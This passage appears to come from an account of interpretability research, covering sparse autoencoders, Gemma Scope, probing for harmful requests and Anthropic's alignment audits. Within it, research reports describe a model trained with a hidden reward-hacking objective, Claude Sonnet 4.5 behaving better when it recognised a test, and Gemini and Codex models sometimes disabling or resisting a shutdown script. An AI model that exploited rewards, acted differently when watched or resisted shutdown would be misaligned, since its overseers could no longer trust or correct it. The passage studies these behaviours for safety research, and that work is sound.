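The team tried two ways to improve the autoencoder in 2024. The Gated SAE, released in April, used a separate step to decide which features were active. According to Shah and colleagues, it was the first public work they knew of to test SAEs rigorously on a language model with more than a billion parameters. Three months later, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced a simpler design, which Gemma Scope uses. It replaces the ReLU with JumpReLU, a thresholding function taken from earlier work on neural networks and later used in Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. Each feature has its own positive threshold, learned during training, and any encoder value below it becomes zero.

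Suppose a feature's encoder value is 3 when its concept is present. When the concept is absent, interference from other features puts the value anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A ReLU removes the negative values but keeps the small positive ones, so the feature is often active on unrelated text. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.5 removes these false activations, but it also reduces the 3 to 2.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes them and leaves the 3 unchanged.

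The loss counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The penalty is the same for strong and weak features, so it doesn't shrink their activations. However, the thresholds are hard to train. Training works by calculating how the loss would change if each parameter in the autoencoder changed slightly. Moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.501 changes nothing for nearly every activation, so the calculation gives zero and the threshold would never move.

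Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over all activations does change, because a few encoder values lie between 0.5 and 0.501. They worked out its slope with respect to a feature's threshold:

slope = p × (e − λ)

In this formula, p measures how many encoder values lie close to the threshold, and e is the average error that switching off the feature would add in those borderline cases. If e is less than λ, the penalty for keeping the feature active exceeds the error it prevents, so training raises the threshold; if e is greater than λ, training lowers it. The software estimates the slope from the encoder values in each batch within a narrow window around the threshold. A window that is too narrow catches few values and makes the estimate noisy, while one that is too wide includes values that are not borderline.

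The team compared the designs on Gemma 2 9B, at three layers, with dictionaries of 131,072 features. At the same sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs, and at least as accurately as OpenAI's TopK. JumpReLU also lets the number of active features vary from token to token, which TopK does not allow, though Gao and colleagues had wanted it. Training takes less compute because JumpReLU doesn't have to sort values to find the largest.

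The features were no easier to understand. Human raters who didn't know which design a feature came from scored all three designs about the same, and so did an automated test. JumpReLU and TopK also produced some features, fewer than 80 per dictionary, that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens and tended to be harder to interpret. The new design therefore brought moderate gains in accuracy and efficiency, which matter most to someone who plans to train hundreds of autoencoders.

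### Four hundred dictionaries for Gemma 2

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) published SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The two models have 68 layers between them, and each site got SAEs of two sizes, which makes 408 combinations of layer, site and size. The team also published SAEs with about a million features at a few layers, and covered three layers of Gemma 2 27B and three of the 9B model's chat version. It released several versions of each SAE with different levels of sparsity, for a total of more than 2,000.

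The main release has more than 30 million features, counting one version of each dictionary, though many probably overlap. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about as many, all for a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The DeepMind team used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations.

The team stored so many activations because it wanted to train many dictionaries on the same data. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Running Gemma on that much text is expensive, and without storage the team would have had to repeat it for each new sparsity setting. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. They noted that generating activations during training would make more sense for a group that had little disk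 space or knew all its settings in advance.

Once the activations were on disk, the bottleneck was reading them back. Eight billion activations from one site in the 9B model fill about 110 terabytes, at 14 kilobytes each. On eight of Google's TPU chips, one training step for a dictionary of 131,072 features took 45 milliseconds and used 4,096 activations, about 56 megabytes. To keep the chips busy, the disks had to supply 1.25 gigabytes per second for the whole run, about 24 hours. Ten dictionaries trained separately on the same site would need ten times that rate.

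The engineers therefore put servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each server reads its own slice of the data and keeps several batches in memory. All the jobs for a given site take their batches from the same servers, so one reading of the disk can supply many dictionaries. Because some jobs run slowly or crash, each job records the batches it has used, and the servers go through the data again for any job that has fallen behind. Two dictionaries may not see exactly the same data in the same order, so comparisons between them are slightly less clean, but Lieberum and colleagues thought the gain in efficiency was well worth it.

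The Gemma Scope team put much less effort into shuffling activations than Anthropic did for Sonnet. It shuffled them only within groups of about a million and guessed, without checking, that a perfect shuffle would make no significant difference. If that guess was right, Anthropic's full shuffle may have improved its dictionaries very little.

Most people in the small group did several jobs, according to the contribution statement. Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed JumpReLU and led the training of the SAEs. Tom Lieberum led the evaluations, writing and fast data loading work, and built the training code with Vikrant Varma. Conmy trained the transcoders and the chat-model SAEs and ran the release of the code and weights. Kramár wrote much of the underlying interpretability code. Nanda wrote the list of open problems and coordinated the launch.

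### Why publish a full set

A student can afford to make steering vectors and linear probes but not a good set of SAEs, and Lieberum and colleagues argued that this expense was limiting research outside industry. The studies of larger models had also mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer. That is enough to find a Golden Gate Bridge feature, but tracing a computation through a model requires dictionaries at every step.

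Shah and colleagues called Gemma 2 the "sweet spot" between being small enough for academics to run and large enough to do something interesting. But researchers cannot use its dictionaries to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models.

Many people want to study chat models, but most of the SAEs were trained on base models, which have had no training in conversation. When the team put a base-model SAE into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's predictions were only slightly worse than with an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The SAEs did worst on a multilingual dataset, and Lieberum and colleagues attributed this to training data that was mostly English.

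Google DeepMind also published a list of problems for others to work on, including comparing SAEs with "fair baselines" on practical tasks and checking whether they find a model's true concepts. Stephen Casper had asked Anthropic for that kind of comparison three months earlier. Anyone with modest computing resources could now attempt it.

### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025 the team released a second set for Gemma 3, the next generation of models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) described its contents in *Gemma Scope 2*, and Google DeepMind gave the storage and parameter totals in its announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

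| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with every layer covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | Every layer of all five models |
| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of every model |
| Tools that span several layers | None | Crosscoders for all models, cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
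| Stored data | About 22.5 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters in the dictionaries | Hundreds of billions | More than 1 trillion |

Most of the additions are for tracing circuits, which Anthropic had made popular that spring. McDougall and colleagues used a variant of the transcoder called the skip-transcoder, which computes

ŷ = Df + b + Wx

where Df + b is the usual sum of feature directions plus an offset, x is the MLP block's input and W is a table of weights. Part of what the block does is linear, meaning that it only multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds up the results. The Wx term takes care of that part, so the transcoder can use its features for the rest. Adding it gave more accurate predictions with the same number of active features.

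Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder was harder to scale, because its number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues limited computation with a version of the GPU software Leo Gao had written at OpenAI, and spread the weights over many chips. They also saved time by starting from their existing single-layer dictionaries. Simply joining these produced many near-copies of the same feature at different layers, so they went through the layers in order and, each time they chose a feature, excluded the most similar ones in later layers.

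Even so, the team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. The attribution graphs these produced were generally simpler than those from ordinary transcoders, as Anthropic had found earlier. For the larger models, researchers have to use either single-layer transcoders or crosscoders, which cover four layers at a time.

The team made two changes to address weaknesses in the earlier dictionaries. They added a penalty on features that are active too often, which removed all those that responded to more than a tenth of tokens. They also used Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct activations reasonably well without the rest. This encourages the autoencoder to keep general features instead of breaking them all up into narrow ones. For the chat models, the team had Gemma 3 answer real users' prompts from public datasets and adapted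 the base-model SAEs to the resulting conversations.

Eight people made the first Gemma Scope. The second involved about five times as much data, but Callum McDougall, who had previously co-authored Anthropic's paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, did "the bulk of this project", according to the contribution statement. The paper also mentions a good deal of supporting work by others. McDougall could do so much because he adapted the training code that Lieberum and Varma had designed, used Rajamanoharan's JumpReLU and kept most of the original training method. This is probably the clearest case at any of the three labs of early engineering reducing the staff needed for a later project.

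By then the team no longer considered SAEs its main line of research, after disappointing results on practical tasks. In the release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team acknowledged that it had given fundamental work on such tools a lower priority, but hoped others would still find the dictionaries useful. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) likewise described the release as support for research outside the company.

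### Use by other researchers

Google DeepMind said the first Gemma Scope had made safety research possible in three areas: hallucination, uncovering secrets that a model knows, and training safer models. Its account does not show how much the dictionaries contributed in each case.

Papers by other groups give some independent evidence. *The Knowledge Microscope* (February 2025), for example, uses JumpReLU SAEs on MLP activations, following Lieberum and colleagues, and concludes that features are better than neurons as units for analysing a model. This agrees with what Anthropic and the outside group led by Cunningham found on much smaller models in 2023. Single neurons are a fairly easy baseline to beat, however, because researchers already knew they were poor units of meaning.

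*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) presents Gemma Scope 2 as a way to connect a model's internal representations with its behaviour. DeepMind listed the effect of fine-tuning on a model's internals as an open problem for both releases, so at least some outsiders are working on the kind of question the team had in mind.

The course material from ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, used the 2024 dictionaries, and the team said in December 2025 that the new set would replace them. People can explore both sets on Neuronpedia without writing code. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 demonstration there focuses on safety-related features in the 27B chat model.

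## Google DeepMind's test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and judged its progress mainly by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. It was unclear how much that accuracy mattered, since nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results of a more practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already be useful on an easier one. So they compared SAEs with the usual method on a task that matters to people outside interpretability.

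### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

The task was to detect, from a model's activations, whether a user was asking for something harmful. The label depended only on the user's intent, so a harmful request was still labeled harmful even if it came with a jailbreak (text meant to get past a model's safety training) and the model complied.

The usual method is a linear probe, which computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

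Here x is the activation, and training sets the weights w and the offset b so that harmful prompts in a labelled dataset score higher than harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the model the team used, an activation has 3,584 entries. An ordinary probe uses all of them, so researchers call it dense. A sparse SAE probe instead uses the strengths of only k SAE features. When k is 1, it checks how active a single feature is.

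The team expected the dense probe to do better on data like its training data, because it can use anything that separates the two classes, including spurious correlations that hold in one dataset and fail elsewhere. If only the harmless prompts contain questions, for example, a probe can do well by detecting question marks. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to rely on such correlations, so the team predicted that it would do better on unfamiliar data.

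| | Training data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a string of characters from an automated search | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Instructions that make a harmful text harmless | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
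| Number of examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The instructions in the third row make the task harder, because a prompt to count the words in a harmful request contains all the words of that request but is itself harmless.

The team took activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Its first SAE results were disappointing, and it suspected that the SAEs' training data had put them at a disadvantage. For the original Gemma Scope release, it had trained the chat-model SAEs on ordinary text laid out as user prompts, without any replies from the model. It then trained some SAEs from scratch on real chats and fine-tuned existing ones on the same kind of data. Both methods improved on the original SAEs by about the same amount, so the team used fine-tuning, which was quicker, for its main results.

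### The scores

The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, a measure called AUROC. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data.

The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features did fit the training data and were nearly perfect on new examples from the same sources. But on unfamiliar data they did clearly worse than the dense probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half the gap.

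Part of the loss came from the SAEs themselves, which had discarded information about harmful intent. When the team trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score barely changed on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. A drop of 0.048 from 0.999 means the probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 the wrong way round, up from about one in 1,000. These probes could use every entry of the reconstruction, so the limit on the number of features can't explain the drop.

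SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a formatting difference between the two datasets. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating them seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers found that only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Doing so probably helped the dense probe too, and Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this tilted the comparison slightly against SAEs.

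### A wider test on 113 datasets

One task on one model is a narrow basis for judging a method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had meanwhile compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. It used the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

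To make the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. They ran this procedure with five standard methods, then again with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were few, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

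On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary ones. The clearest example was a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence. One feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had worked across languages, but it was a hand-picked example from a much larger model.

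Kantamneni and colleagues also re-examined an earlier result favouring SAEs. In October 2024, Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest values in this way, the share of datasets on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information from several tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%, which meant that more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

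This study is not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda are among its five authors. However, the two lead authors, who ran the experiments, were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### The decision to deprioritise

Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but said they would not have changed their research direction because of those results alone. Other groups had found that simpler methods beat SAEs at steering models and at removing dangerous knowledge from them. SAEs also had known faults, such as feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some examples because a more specific feature activates instead. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they outperform simpler methods.

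The team therefore stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs, at least temporarily, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It also doubted that related tools such as transcoders would soon be a "gamechanger". It planned to compare different versions of a model, study models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and try to interpret models that reason at length before answering.

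The team still kept SAEs as a tool, mainly for exploring unexplained behaviour and finding flaws in datasets. It also saw value in research on why SAEs fail and how to train them more efficiently, and said it might return to SAEs if their core problems became easier to solve. Nine months later it released Gemma Scope 2 for other researchers to use.

### What the test could and could not show

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment was weaker evidence about SAEs than the team supposed. It tested whether sparse probes, which rely on only a few concepts, generalise better than dense ones. They might not, even if the SAE were perfect and had an understandable feature for everything in the model. He therefore took the result as evidence about the limits of interpretability more generally, on a task where he had seen no strong reason to expect interpretability to help.

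Nanda replied that many results together had changed his mind. He would have been content if SAEs had come close to the dense probe, but he thought a large gap meant that they had failed to find the right concepts. Either harmful intent is not a single concept inside the model, or the SAEs were not good enough to find it. Smith and colleagues had admitted in their post that they could not tell which, and were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should win. The test on reconstructions supports Nanda, since it showed that the SAE had lost relevant information. Marks's point still applies to the rest of the gap. Arthur Conmy, a team member, partly agreed with Marks and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general.

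Marks thought a fairer test would let people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropped the least relevant. On unfamiliar data this raised the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while a third task seemed to need all eight features. These gains were much smaller than the losses from moving to unfamiliar data.

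Another objection is that a linear probe can be trained only after someone has chosen a concept and collected labelled examples, and it is then close to the ideal tool for finding that concept. A reader of the March post added that a model may represent harm slightly differently from how the benchmarks define it. An SAE that captured the model's version would then score worse than a probe, even though it described the model correctly. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs can predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

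Tom McGrath of Goodfire defended the method on similar grounds, arguing that unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, is the only way to learn something new. Nanda agreed that the method remained promising for discovery. But the original hope was for a complete and crisp breakdown of the model's concepts, and he thought such a breakdown should have done better on this task.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, later made the case for discovery in more detail. They argue that the negative results all involve concepts that researchers specified beforehand, while the successes come from searching for concepts nobody had specified. These successes include a list of themes that predict which news headlines people click on, and the features Anthropic found while tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Movva had worked on the headline research, so the paper partly defends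 its authors' own work. The distinction still fits most of the evidence, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) draws much the same conclusion from SAEBench, a set of tests that compares many kinds of SAE with simple baselines.

It is less certain that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed flaws in two datasets through SAE features, but then found that an ordinary probe could have detected the same flaws. A commenter who replied to Marks under the March post also thought it unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than other methods, some of which need fewer resources or don't need access to a model's internals.

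Later work has also made the dense probe's near-perfect score look less impressive. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests, when tested on an independent set of prompts, flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. AUROC can hide this kind of failure because it measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, not whether the alarm threshold is in the right place. The finding suggests that DeepMind's unfamiliar data was easier than what a monitor may face in use, though it doesn't show that SAEs would do better.

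### "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability"

By September 2025 Nanda had come to doubt the larger aim behind SAEs as well as SAEs themselves. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda now thought the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. In December the Google DeepMind team explained in an essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had given up trying to work out everything a network does. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and use whatever methods solve them.

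The essay mainly recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for goals researchers can't yet study directly. One goal was to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. As the proxy task, two researchers supervised by the team trained a model on data in which every example had such a cue, and tried to stop the model learning it without changing the data. A proxy task is only useful if success on it would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. The accuracy of an SAE's reconstructions did not meet this standard, because nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would allow researchers to do. Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector that only catches models openly planning to lie would do well on an easy benchmark but miss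 real deception.

The team also advised starting with the simplest method that might work and moving to more complicated ones only if it fails. One of its examples was Anthropic's use of a simple steering vector to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. Another was the team's own study, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

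The team still wants researchers to follow their curiosity, but it aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and then looks for an objective way to check the findings. In one project, researchers using SAEs to study false answers found features that were active on names the model knew facts about. They confirmed the finding by changing these features, which made the model invent answers about unknown names or claim not to know simple facts about familiar ones.

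The remaining principle was comparative advantage. Interpretability researchers are used to working with activations and testing competing explanations of odd behaviour, so the team looks for safety problems where those skills help, and no longer minds whether the result counts as interpretability. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind listed monitoring models with probes and investigating apparent misbehaviour among its priorities, and still included SAEs among the methods for suggesting hypotheses. In one example, researchers fed Grok 4's answers to an open model and used SAEs on that model to find that Grok was unusually cautious, without needing access to Grok's own activations.

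### Giving up, or chasing quick wins

In the essay, the team answered several objections it expected, including that it was giving up. It replied "Maybe?" and conceded that it had abandoned complete reverse-engineering as a goal. It still aimed to make AGI safe, and thought that partial understanding would be enough to help.

The team also conceded that it might be trading breakthroughs for quick wins. The most important discoveries may come from open-ended work, and the team's members disagreed about how much of it to do. But they believed that too many researchers already preferred such work because they enjoyed it. They described the two-week limit as a point at which a researcher would consciously choose between carrying on and trying another approach to the same hard problem.

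Richard Ngo, who has written widely on AI safety, objected in a comment that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking researchers to justify their work by its expected impact steers them away from such discoveries. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March post, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Neither offered evidence that would settle the question for interpretability, which is too young to have much of a track record.

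Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic is a more concrete counterexample, and the essay itself discusses it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but is wary of letting them guide the research. On one project he supervised, the researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they produced something testable. DeepMind's team considered his approach unusually successful, but attributed its success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

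Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs and sparse models, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, stressing that he spoke only for himself. He compared the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. He also expected that a fix would be more likely to keep working on future models if researchers understood it. He argued that ambitious research also has good ways to measure progress, such as replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and checking whether the model still performs well. He wrote that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind.

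Gao and the DeepMind team agree that research needs measurable feedback, but they disagree about whether a better score for understanding is worth having before anyone can use it for something else. The essay argues that ambitious work should be tested on practical tasks like any other work. A later critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that this standard favours methods that beat simple baselines over methods that produce understanding. The SAE results show why the team distrusts measures of understanding on their own, but they don't show that testing on a practical task would reveal a deep insight at an early stage.

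### How early the test could have come

Google DeepMind wrote in the essay that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by tracking reconstruction and sparsity instead of practical tasks. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he had not learned much in the first half of that year.

The test needed labelled prompts, a linear probe and an SAE for a model that could recognise harmful requests. Researchers had been training linear probes on neural networks since at least 2016. The team had its own SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B by the summer of 2024, so it could have begun this experiment about seven months before it published the results. Casper had already called for such comparisons, and so had the team in its list of open problems. Conmy had co-written a 2024 study in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons.

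A rougher version of the test was possible even earlier, before the team had spent most of a year on better SAE designs, and it would probably have given much the same answer. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024 and found only a slight improvement in probing, which was not statistically significant. A reader of the March post recalled comparing linear probes with several other ways of finding directions in 2023, but leaving out SAEs because they were only just appearing. At that stage, supporters could have blamed a poor result on an immature method.

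The posts give some clues to why the team could stop. It had made a prediction that could fail, and the baseline took little compute to run on the same data. The people who judged the method had built it. Rajamanoharan, who had developed the JumpReLU design, co-led the study, and seven of Gemma Scope's ten authors co-wrote the March post, so nobody could easily dismiss the result as the work of outsiders who had trained their SAEs badly. The team also reported that Google gave it a lot of freedom to choose its research.

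The team's members had other work to move to, and some of their engineering remained useful. By January 2026 Google had added probes to Gemini models in production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) thanks Vikrant Varma and Tom Lieberum, who had built the training code for Gemma Scope, for their "foundational engineering tooling".

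## Anthropic's interpretability team turns to safety audits, 2025–2026

Google DeepMind announced its interpretability team's change of course in two blog posts in December 2025. Anthropic's team was already moving in a similar direction but took another year to publish its own account. Before then, the team worked increasingly on alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has goals or habits that its developers did not intend.

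### A hidden objective

In March 2025 Anthropic published the results of a game designed to give researchers practice at such audits. A "red" team trained a model with a known defect, a goal of pleasing reward models, and kept the details secret. Reward models are the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and they can have biases, such as overrating answers with some irrelevant quality. The red team trained the model on texts describing supposed biases of this kind, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model came to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded. For example, it put chocolate into recipes where chocolate didn't belong.

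Four "blue" teams then investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, each received one of the model's 52 odd behaviours and had to explain its root cause. This is harder than noticing the behaviour, because an auditor who spots the chocolate could attribute it to a quirk about cooking and miss the goal that also produces the other 51 behaviours.

Three of the four teams found the goal. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts meant to get the model to reveal the goal, and searches of the training data. SAEs helped auditors connect an odd answer with its source. They could look up which features were active on the answer, then read the training texts that activated those features most strongly. Some of those texts described the biases of reward models.

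The game came closer to what Stephen Casper had asked for than the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration did, because the task was fixed in advance and the auditors did not know the answer. But it is weak evidence that anyone needed an SAE, because the training texts discussed the biases openly and a team could also find them by searching the data directly. If a model picked up a bad goal by accident, its training data would probably contain no documents describing the goal.

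### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour in 2025, the model got perfect scores on some of the tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. This made the scores hard to interpret, because the model might behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

Jack Lindsey's team tried to make the model less aware of the test by steering it. The usual way to build a steering vector for this is to subtract one average activation from another:

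v = (average on prompts that look like tests) − (average on prompts that look real)

The software then subtracts cv from each activation while the model runs, where c sets the strength. This requires only two sets of prompts and a way to change activations during a run, so it works without a dictionary.

Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when its awareness of the test was suppressed, though it still behaved well most of the time. So its perfect score had partly depended on recognising the test. Alternatively, the steering may have damaged the model and made it misbehave for reasons unrelated to the test. Steering with random directions of the same strength is the natural control for that.

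Nanda put this work first among the case studies that influenced his own team's change of direction. He was impressed that a simple technique had answered a question about a model that was about to be released.

### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE returns a list of active features, and someone still has to work out what they mean. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that attribution graphs also need this kind of interpretation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that turns an activation into English text. Subhash Kantamneni had earlier co-led the study of 113 datasets in which SAE probes added almost nothing to ordinary ones.

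A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation, inserted into a fixed prompt where a token would normally go, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to predict the activation. If h is the activation, z the text and ĥ the prediction, the chain is

h → z → ĥ

and training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². An SAE has the same goal, but it has to squeeze the activation through a short list of feature strengths. Here the activation has to pass through a few paragraphs of text. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor has no other way to recover it.

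Both models start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer that the activations come from. The copies don't work at first, because the verbalizer has never seen an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. So the training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to write each summary from the activation on the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
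2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations, and each description earns a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor can predict the activation from it. Reinforcement learning makes the better descriptions more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the NLA's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the NLA's error is 0.15 and guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The first stage usually reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 0.65 of the variance, but the models and the treatment of the activations differ, so the numbers don't show which method is more accurate.

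This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Starting from summaries and penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing together prevent this in practice.

### What the descriptions were good for

The most convincing example came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions led them to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still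 in the original language.

That is a good result because the description only had to show the researchers where to look, and they could then check the result themselves.

The team repeated the rhyming experiment from the circuit tracing work. Given the line about grabbing a carrot, Opus 4.6 also seemed to plan to end the next line with "rabbit" before starting it. The team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". It ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two predictions. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

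NLAs also produce false details. For example, a description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually stayed close to the passage's theme, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore looked for recurring themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single details.

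This makes it harder to judge one of the method's main uses, which is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The blog monkfrom.earth reports that the method detected such suspicion in 26% of problems in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real use of Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewriting a test to be more realistic lowered the rate. Both results are what you would expect if the method works, but the verbalizer is itself a version of Claude. It might infer from an activation that the text looks like a benchmark, even if the model under study made no use of that fact. Because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, the team checked its case studies with other methods, including steering, attribution graphs and inspection of the training data.

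Finally, the researchers returned to the model with the hidden objective and had AI agents investigate it. Agents with access to an NLA found the root cause more often than agents with the baseline tools. They could do so without the training data that had caused the problem, and the NLA had not been trained on those data either. This is an advance on the 2025 game with the same model, in which the SAE was useful largely because auditors could match its features with training texts.

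The method takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer has the same architecture as the model under study, so describing a single activation means generating several paragraphs with a second large model. Encoding an activation with an SAE takes only one multiplication by its encoder. NLAs are therefore better suited to investigating a suspicious transcript than to monitoring every token.

### The Jacobian lens

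In July 2026 Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Lindsey and others at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a less resource-intensive way to read activations. In *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, Bownds (2026) describes it as a tool for finding the concepts that activations are "poised to verbalize".

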